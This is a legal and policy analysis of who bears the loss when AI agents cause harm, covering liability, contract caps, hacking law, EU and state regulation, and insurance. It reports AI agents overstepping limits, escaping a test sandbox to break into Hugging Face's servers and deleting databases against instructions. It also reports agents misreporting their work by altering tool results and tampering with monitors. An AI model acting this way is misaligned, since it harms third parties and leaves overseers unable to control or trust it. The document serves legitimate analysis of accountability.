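Dividing the loss between developer, deployer and user assumes that someone can tell which agent acted and for whom. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

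Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean tying each action of an AI agent to a responsible human. Chocron and colleagues have tested a method for this in which an investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The model's vendor then searches a short period of its logs for the phrase to find the account running the agent. The method works only if a vendor hosts the model and the agent is still active enough to read the phrase.

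Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans liable is not enough, because owners often cannot know what an agent is about to do. They also want "thick" identification, separating AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the right one. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits. Each of its legally valid actions would carry a digital certificate that identifies the owner, and its AI manager could give subordinate agents narrower permissions.

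Paying damages would leave an A-corp with less money and computing power for its goals, so its managers would have a reason to prevent harm and to exclude agents with other goals. A-corps that were bad at this would eventually run out of money.

The certificates could help victims even if the rest of the scheme failed. But an agent might do harm without using its certificate. Arbel and colleagues say the A-corp has then legally done nothing, which could leave the victim no better off than today. The deterrent is more doubtful, because it works only on a model that expects the penalty. A fine would not deter a model that thinks its targets are simulated, as Mythos 5 often did.

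### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability and evidence that someone else was at fault.

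The statute would have barred Air Canada's argument, but it creates no new liability. A developer can't argue that the model acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. When the behaviour was hidden, the two arguments rest on nearly the same facts, so judges will have to decide whether a defendant who pleads unforeseeability is really making the prohibited argument. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition narrow but targeted, which seems right.

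The provision on other people's fault may matter more in practice. A developer can blame the deployer for giving an agent too much access, the deployer can blame the developer for inadequate testing, and either can blame a user who gave reckless instructions. The jury then assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility.

### What the developers' terms say

Companies can use contracts to change how the loss is divided between them. Gabison and Xian think contracts are the best way to do this, once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable without one.

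Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, limit what each side can recover from the other in two ways. They exclude consequential and indirect damages, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. Lost business and lost data are the losses a company is likely to suffer when an agent deletes its records. The terms also cap any remaining liability at the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, found the same twelve-month cap in OpenAI's business terms of May 2025, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

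Deployers may have even less protection when they use new features. Under its business terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, OpenAI accepts "no liability arising out of or in connection with beta services". OpenAI's *Service Terms* define beta services to include features in preview or early access, so a deployer that adopts a new kind of agent early may have no claim.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to outsiders. Under the May 2026 version of Anthropic's terms (also on ConductAtlas), customers indemnify Anthropic against claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its rules. Because an agent almost always acts on its customer's inputs, Anthropic could argue that this covers most claims over an agent's actions, though a court might well disagree. In return, developers mainly promise to cover claims that their models infringe intellectual property, which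 doesn't help a deployer whose agent has damaged a building.

Chang regards this bargaining as healthy because the law makes the decision-maker liable and companies then redistribute the risk by negotiation. That is plausible for a large employer dealing with Workday, but a small firm that clicks "accept" on the vendor's terms has not negotiated. For companies with more bargaining power, *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026) recommends indemnities and clauses on containment, adversarial testing, human approval for privileged actions and cooperation after an incident.

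### A $10 million flood

Suppose a property manager (the deployer) pays a developer $100,000 a year for an agent that runs an office building's water system. The agent opens a valve it was told to leave shut and floods a laboratory next door, ruining $10 million of equipment. A court finds both companies careless and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer and 40% to the property manager. Under a rule like California's for economic losses, the laboratory can collect the full $10 million from either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other.

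Suppose also that the contract caps each party's liability at one year's fees, and that the cap covers claims for contribution but not indemnities. OpenAI's terms also exempt indemnities from their cap.

| Contract | Laboratory collects from | Deployer finally bears | Developer finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Either company | $4 million | $6 million |
| Cap | Deployer | $9.9 million | $100,000 |
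| Cap | Developer | $100,000 | $9.9 million |
| Cap, and the deployer must indemnify the developer | Developer | $10 million | Nothing |

The cap does not reduce the laboratory's claim, because a contract binds only its parties and the laboratory never accepted the developer's terms. But the cap makes the split between developer and deployer depend heavily on which of them the laboratory pursues. It will often choose the deployer, which is named in the building's management contract and whose mistakes are easier to prove. If the deployer cannot pay, the laboratory will turn to the developer, and the deployer's promise to indemnify the developer will be worth little.

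The outcome also depends on what the developer knew. If the behaviour was hidden, the court might find that only the deployer was careless, for example because it gave the agent control of the valve. The deployer would then owe the whole $10 million and could recover at most $100,000 under the contract. If the developer had seen similar behaviour in tests and told nobody, the deployer could argue that this was gross negligence and that the cap does not apply. If the developer's share were still 60%, winning that argument would save the deployer $5.9 million.

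A user who has accepted the terms of service is in a weaker position than a third party who has not, because the terms' limits on liability may apply to the user's losses. European consumers have more protection, because companies cannot use contract terms to avoid liability under the EU's product liability directive.

### When the logs are missing

The deployer cannot recover anything from the developer without proving what the agent did. Hua and colleagues point out that the developer may hold the logs, in which case the deployer has to get its evidence from the company it is suing. The developer can search its own records for a breach of its usage rules, which would trigger the indemnity, while the deployer may have no record showing that the model ignored an instruction.

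The agent may have altered the record as well. According to Hua and colleagues, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had changed the results their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. Hidden behaviour also tends to be discovered late. If a provider deletes its logs after 30 days and the customer notices the damage after six weeks, the best evidence will be gone before anyone has a reason to keep it.

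Low liability caps make the problem worse. A deployer that can recover at most $100,000 will not spend $150,000 on experts to reconstruct what happened. The developer then pays nothing, even if a complete log would have shown that its model was to blame.

Hua and colleagues propose that providers make specific promises, for example that an agent will never delete anything without permission, and set money aside to back them. Software would record each of the agent's actions and send the user a signed fingerprint of the log, which would expose any later change to the records it covers. An independent verifier would check claims, and the user would win automatically if the provider failed to produce a matching log within three days.

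In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form, with false alarms in 7.4% of cases. The approach suits hidden behaviour fairly well, because a promise not to delete records without permission covers any unauthorised deletion, whatever the model's reason. But the payment is a fixed sum that may be far below the loss, and the design depends on the agent being unable to tamper with the recording software.

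## What prosecutors and regulators can do

Contracts can shift a loss from one company to another, but they do not bind prosecutors or regulators, who can act even if no victim sues. Misaligned behaviour is particularly hard to prosecute because hacking laws punish people who meant to break in. Regulators and state attorneys general have wider powers, which they began to use in the second half of 2026.

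### Hacking law and the missing intention

The main federal law against hacking in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. Its text, in section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, contains three offences that come close to describing an AI agent's intrusion:

- Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. The maximum sentence is usually one year in prison, or five if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the offender acted for commercial gain.
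- Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage, under section 1030(a)(5)(B). A first offender faces up to five years if, for example, the losses reach $5,000 within a year or the damage affects ten or more computers.
- Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness. A first offender faces up to one year.

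The Act counts a company as a person, and a court can fine a company convicted of a felony. The maximum fine is generally $500,000 or twice the loss the crime caused, whichever is greater.

All three offences require intentional access. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a human who knowingly broke into another organisation as OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime, but finds the question more complex when an agent does it. Zick doubts that the Act fits, since nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, and suggests negligence instead. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention will be hard to attribute to the company (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

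Lawyers who think a prosecution is possible rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. He had tried to limit the copying but misjudged the rate, and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 on the problem. Morris argued that he never meant to stop anyone using their computers, but the Second Circuit held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

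*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites *Morris* to support a case against an AI developer, because Morris's program also did its damage without further direction. But Morris wrote the program to enter computers he had no right to use, while OpenAI told its agents to attack targets inside a closed test. The court also relied on a Senate report showing that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, which is much how a developer would describe an escape from a sandbox.

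*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) set a lower bar for intent. A car owner complained that a software update sent by satellite radio had trapped his car's communications unit in a cycle of restarts and drained the battery. Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021) explains that a federal court in Georgia let the CFAA claim continue because intent requires only that the access was not a careless or inadvertent mistake. The ruling is a weak precedent because the judge was assessing only the complaint, Porsche denied that it could update the units remotely, and Seyfarth later reported a proposed settlement. Even on the owner's account, someone intended the update to reach the cars.

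A prosecutor would have a stronger case if employees knew that agents were escaping and let them continue. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they had known it. In June, OpenAI's staff advised letting a suspicious run continue. That looks more like carelessness than an attempt to avoid the truth, though the same advice would look much worse after July. If the behaviour was hidden, the prosecutor would have almost no case, because people can't intend behaviour they didn't expect.

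The FBI had not announced an investigation by late September 2026. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche made a broader promise to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

### Is it reckless to test with the safeguards off?

Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could accuse OpenAI of disregarding a known risk, because it switched off the safeguards for its hacking test but left one connection to the outside world. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour. Michael Zweiback, who used to run a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, says that prosecutors have statutes they can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that they might want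 to make an example of such a company.

The legal news site Above the Law disagrees, comparing the test to a car maker's crash test, where removing the brakes is no crime. Developers routinely remove safeguards to measure how well a model can hack, since a model's refusal to try reveals little about its ability. OpenAI also tried to contain the models, which suggests it took the risk seriously.

I would be a mistake to settle this by asking only whether the safeguards were off.

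The containment matters more. Testing a model without safeguards is harmless in a closed environment, but much less so if the model can reach outside systems. After agents took control of an internal service in early July, OpenAI had reason to doubt its containment, so the argument that it was reckless is stronger for the tests it resumed on 7 July than for the earlier ones.

A prosecutor who won this argument could still lose the case, because section 1030(a)(5)(B) requires intentional access as well as reckless damage. The government must also prove that there was damage, which the Act defines as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Running code on Hugging Face's production machines may qualify, but reading a few hundred rows of a database probably doesn't. Recklessness may matter more in private disputes, where a finding of gross negligence can lift the cap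 on a developer's liability.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Such a record is a good defense against a charge of recklessness if it shows careful thought, but it will be strong evidence for the prosecution if it shows that a manager knew the containment was weak.

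### Private claims and the executive order

Section 1030(g) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over violations of the Act. This would help companies that have no remedy in negligence, because the Act defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. Suppose an AI agent enters a company's servers, and the company spends $60,000 checking them but finds nothing broken. The economic-loss rule may well block a negligence claim, but the company could recover the full $60,000 under section 1030(g), because its loss exceeds the $5,000 threshold.

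The company must first prove a violation, which requires showing intentional access. The section also bars claims for negligent software design or manufacture, and a developer would cite that bar against anyone who sued over a badly built sandbox. Victims have two years to sue from the act or from discovering the damage. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported at the end of September that OpenAI was facing a suit over its agents' attacks.

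Intent is much easier to prove when a company sends its agent to a website on purpose. In *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, Amazon objects to an agent that shops on its site at customers' request. The Ninth Circuit heard argument in June. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, describes the question before the court as whether the AI company commits a hacking offence if the user consents to the agent's access and Amazon does not. The dispute is about permission, so the ruling may affect ordinary commercial agents more than escaped ones.

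President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data and then use it for an unlawful purpose.

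Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That seems too strong, because the order changes prosecutors' priorities but can't remove the requirement of intent from a statute. Its other provisions are mild. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, and the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence.

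### The gap in British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same weakness. Section 1 requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act and is reckless about whether it will impair a computer. Section 3 also treats "causing an act to be done" as doing the act, which might include setting an AI agent to work.

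The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that this is enough. Recklessness in section 3 concerns the harm that a deliberate act may cause, so the offence would not seem to cover someone who did not know the act would take place. Mishcon de Reya identifies the same gap in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm online should be an offence. Parliament would have to create that offence, because under the current Act foreseeing a risk falls short of knowing about an unauthorised act.

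### What the EU can demand

In Europe, a company attacked by an AI agent may be the first to answer to a regulator. HSF Kramer explains that if the attack exposed personal data, the company must normally notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, regardless of who or what carried out the attack. The authority can then examine the company's security. Companies in essential sectors may also have to warn cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours.

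The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models, keep them secure and reduce serious risks. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office without undue delay.

A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is uncertain whether the attack on Hugging Face meets this definition. Hidden behaviour also delays reporting. The Commission can still pursue a developer that failed to look for it, because inadequate evaluation is itself a breach of the Act.

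Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

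The Next Web reported in October that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers thought the Act did not cover such testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Those lawyers have a reasonable textual argument. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers are still using for research. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face intrusion to a model it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, as was at least one of the Claude models involved in Anthropic's incidents. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

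That last phrase is of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines it as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these attacks. Yet exempting every unreleased model would leave the most dangerous tests with the least regulation. It would be safer for the Commission to focus on the models already on sale and ask whether their developers had properly assessed and reduced the risks.

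### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

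California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. A report to the state would not have informed the public anyway.

One category in the statute requires no injury and fits hidden behaviour well. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. A state lawyer could argue that a hacking test is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so tampering with monitors during one should count. No court appears to have considered this argument.

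New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but a much shorter deadline.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
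| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Congress could override both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

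### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have mostly relied on older, broader laws against deceptive or unfair business practices, which apply even if no one intended a break-in.

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing its dangers, and seeks to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. The complaint makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants damages, an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and up to $10,000 per violation.

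Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. They argue that OpenAI deceived the public about these dangers. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

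These suits mainly concern what a chatbot told its users, and the intrusions led to separate actions. In August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena. On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026).

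California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI is the most direct test of liability for misaligned behaviour. The state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

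The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). It also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these were successful attacks. In one incident on 20 September, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for another two hours. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

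The deception claim seems the stronger of the two. If OpenAI told the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, the state can prove that statement false without showing that anyone could have predicted what the agents would do. The agents' hidden behaviour is therefore a poor defence. The public nuisance claim is less predictable. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought the state had stretched the doctrine too far.

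The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total for both would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, or $88 million if each of the 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack does.

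### An order to stop costs more than most fines

On 28 September Florida sought a potentially much more expensive remedy, a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists other requests, including a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. The motion quotes OpenAI's leaders on the need for caution. It is doubtful that such an order would have force outside Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, and OpenAI trains its models elsewhere.

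To compare the sums for the developer with annual sales of €30 billion, we assume that one euro equals one dollar and that a fifth of its sales are in the EU. We also assume that it keeps 70% of its revenue after computing costs and that a new model would add $5 million a day to its profit.

| Measure | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | Up to $1 million |
| California's penalties, counting 80 incidents | $400,000 |
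| California's penalties, counting 17,600 actions | $88 million |
| Court order that delays a new model by 90 days | $450 million |
| Largest EU fine | $900 million |
| EU order to stop selling for six months | $2.1 billion |

The maximum SB 53 penalty is less than the profit the new model makes in five hours. The largest EU fine is large, but a ban on EU sales would cost the company as much after about 78 days, and the Commission could impose both. These figures don't include revenue lost from customers who switch permanently to a competitor.

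Courts and regulators are reluctant to shut down a product that millions of people use, so the expected cost of such an order is well below the figures in the table. A developer can make an order less likely by stopping voluntarily. OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models when Florida filed its motion, and it responded that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

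## Which existing insurance policies pay

Insurance rarely covers a regulator's fine or the sales a company loses when a regulator takes its product off the market. It can cover clean-up, lost business, legal defence and damages, but only if the loss results from an event that the policy describes. Insurers wrote most of those descriptions with accidents, hackers and careless professionals in mind, and an AI agent's conduct may fit none of them.

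### Four policies and their triggers

A business that builds or uses AI agents is likely to hold four kinds of policy. Each has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything.

- General liability insurance covers outsiders' claims for bodily injury or property damage resulting from an accident, which insurers call an "occurrence". It also covers some claims over defamation and advertising.
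- Cyber insurance covers the policyholder's own costs after a security event, such as unauthorised access or malicious code, and usually some claims by other people affected. Some policies add cover for "system failure", typically an unplanned outage with no attacker.
- Professional liability insurance, which technology companies buy as errors and omissions (E&O) cover, responds when somebody claims that the company did its work badly. The claim must allege a "wrongful act", such as a negligent mistake.
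- Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims that a company's leaders managed it badly or misled its shareholders.

In the first of two hypothetical cases, a firm that sells booking software gives an agent valid credentials for its live database, and the agent deletes the data, much as happened at PocketOS. The firm spends $200,000 rebuilding its records, loses $300,000 in business and faces $500,000 in customer claims. In the second, a developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into 40 servers at a company that has never dealt with the developer. The company spends $1.6 million on the clean-up and demands that sum from the developer.

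The table shows which policies would probably pay if none of them mentioned AI.

| Policy | Deletion: firm's own $500,000 | Deletion: customers' $500,000 | Break-in: victim's own policy | Break-in: developer's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | No | Probably not | No | Uncertain |
| Cyber | Only as a "system failure" | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| E&O | No | Probably | No | Possibly, if the victim alleges carelessness |
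| D&O | No | No | No | Only for claims against the directors |

### Deletion with valid credentials

Cyber insurance usually covers a lost database only if an intruder caused the loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses PocketOS as its example of a company's own agent deleting records with valid credentials, which involves no attacker and so may not trigger coverage.

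The firm's best reply is that permission to use a database does not include permission to destroy it. Cyber policies commonly treat an employee's theft of company data as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The argument would fit Jason Lemkin's case fairly well, because he had told Replit's agent to change nothing. It is weaker if the firm gave the agent broad permissions and no instructions about deletion. A written ban on deleting records might therefore help a claim considerably, even if the agent ignores it.

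Cover for system failure could fill the gap, depending on how the policy defines the term. A definition that includes any unintended outage would probably cover the deletion. If the definition requires a malfunction, the insurer can argue that the database worked perfectly by carrying out a valid command. Claims Journal reports that when an agent acts as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify the decision as a non-cyber event.

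General liability insurance won't pay the firm's own costs, because it covers only harm to others. It probably won't pay the customers' claims either, since the standard American form does not count electronic data as tangible property. Those claims belong under the E&O policy, but National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* warns that an insurer may argue that relying on an AI tool's output is not a "professional service". If the insurer won that argument and the cyber policy had no system-failure cover, the firm would bear the whole $1 million.

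The firm's claim for its own costs depends little on whether the behaviour was hidden, because the insurer assesses what happened to the system rather than what the firm should have foreseen. Known behaviour can be harder to insure, however. If the firm saw the agent delete records in testing and left this out of its insurance application, the insurer might try to cancel the policy.

### An attack on a stranger

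The victim of the break-in is much better placed. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British disputes law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access, whoever or whatever carried it out. They may pay for the investigation, data restoration and lost business. The victim's customers would need a policy that covers interruptions at their suppliers.

The payment also depends on how the policy counts events. Suppose the victim has a deductible of $50,000 per event, and each of the 40 servers costs $40,000 to clean. If the break-in counts as one event, the insurer pays $1.55 million. If each server counts as a separate event, every loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Stewarts expects disputes over whether thousands of agent actions amount to one event or several.

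The developer will find it harder to claim on its insurance. Its cyber policy mainly protects its own systems, and Stewarts doubts that an agent acting on someone else's servers would count as a system failure at the developer. The E&O policy requires a wrongful act, and showing that the agent "went rogue" is probably not enough. The victim must allege that the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack. An E&O insurer could also object that the developer was testing its own model and providing no service to anyone.

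A policy's requirement of a wrongful act matters more under strict liability than in a negligence case. In a negligence case, a developer that took reasonable care owes the victim nothing, and the policy may still pay for the defence if the victim alleges carelessness. Under strict liability, a careful developer can owe damages that a policy limited to negligent acts may not cover.

Many policies also exclude harm that the policyholder intended. An agent that steals passwords and hides its tracks appears to be acting deliberately, so an insurer might try to attribute the agent's intention to the policyholder. Stewarts thinks the policyholder should start by arguing that intent is a human state of mind. That seems the better argument. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement without finding that the airline meant to deceive anyone.

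General liability insurance might cover a stranger's claim, but only if the victim can show property damage or another covered injury. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance may apply if shareholders sue the developer's directors for ignoring or concealing the risk.

### How much cover is silent

When these policies don't mention AI, any cover they give for AI losses is called "silent". Trout and colleagues, citing the insurance broker Aon, report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents and so benefits if businesses worry about their existing cover. The estimate is still plausible, because the standard AI exclusions had been available for only about three months.

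The 90% figure shows only how rarely insurers and customers had agreed in advance who would pay for an agent's mistakes. It does not mean that insurers would pay 90% of the losses. For example, the booking firm's policies could all be silent on AI and still leave it with half its loss.

Insurers may also be underestimating the AI risks they cover. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

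Insurers faced a similar problem with hacking. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that businesses successfully claimed for cyberattacks under older policies that did not rule them out. Insurers then excluded cyber losses from those policies and sold separate cover.

### The new AI exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026:

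- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies that cover finished products and completed work.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. Trout and colleagues think this definition is workable for an exclusion but object that it treats a simple text generator and an agent that takes actions as the same risk. The models behind today's agents write text and code, so an agent would almost certainly fall within the definition.

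CG 40 47 would barely affect the deletion or the break-in, because general liability insurance was unlikely to pay much for either. It matters far more when an agent controls physical equipment. In the earlier example of the flooded laboratory, the property manager could have to pay $9.9 million for ruined equipment. A general liability policy with a high enough limit would probably cover that, but probably not if CG 40 47 were attached.

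W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already gone further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies (fiduciary policies cover people who manage employee benefit plans). Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes the wording. The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, to statements about AI, and to regulators' demands that a company investigate AI risks. In the deletion example, it would remove the E&O cover for the customers' $500,000.

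Berkley's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. This is nearly the same as the definition in the EU's AI Act, whose drafters wanted a broad law. An email spam filter would arguably count as AI. Policyholder Pulse notes that the exclusion, read literally, could apply to tools that companies have used for years.

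Small differences in wording can decide who loses cover. A sample exclusion in Dubose and Van Houten (2026), *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, applies to claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, but only if the use is "by the insured". If a developer's agent attacked a third party, the developer would lose cover under this exclusion, but the third party could still claim under its own policy. An exclusion for any use of AI, by anyone, could bar both claims.

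State regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, according to reporting by The Information that Trout and colleagues cite. PYMNTS reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Approval allows an insurer to use a form but doesn't require it to. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions but notes that not all of them use the exclusions. Nobody has published the share of policies that now contain an AI exclusion.

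Policyholders have several arguments against a broad exclusion. American courts read exclusions narrowly and generally require an insurer to defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it may be covered. If a customer sues over missing backups as well as the agent's conduct, the firm might therefore keep its defence cover. Courts may also reject an exclusion that would remove most of the cover the policy promised, which could help a company that uses AI in nearly all its work. But insurers will point out that courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so AI need not be the only cause of the loss.

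The date an exclusion takes effect can matter a great deal for hidden behaviour, which people often discover late. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happened during the policy year, even if the claim comes later, whereas E&O and D&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy year. Suppose an agent corrupts a customer's records in November, the company's E&O insurer adds an AI exclusion on 1 January, and the customer notices and sues in February. The new policy applies, so the company has no cover, even though it was insured when the damage happened. Had the company noticed in December, it could probably have kept its cover by reporting the problem to the insurer before the renewal.

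### Cyber insurers add cover, with low caps

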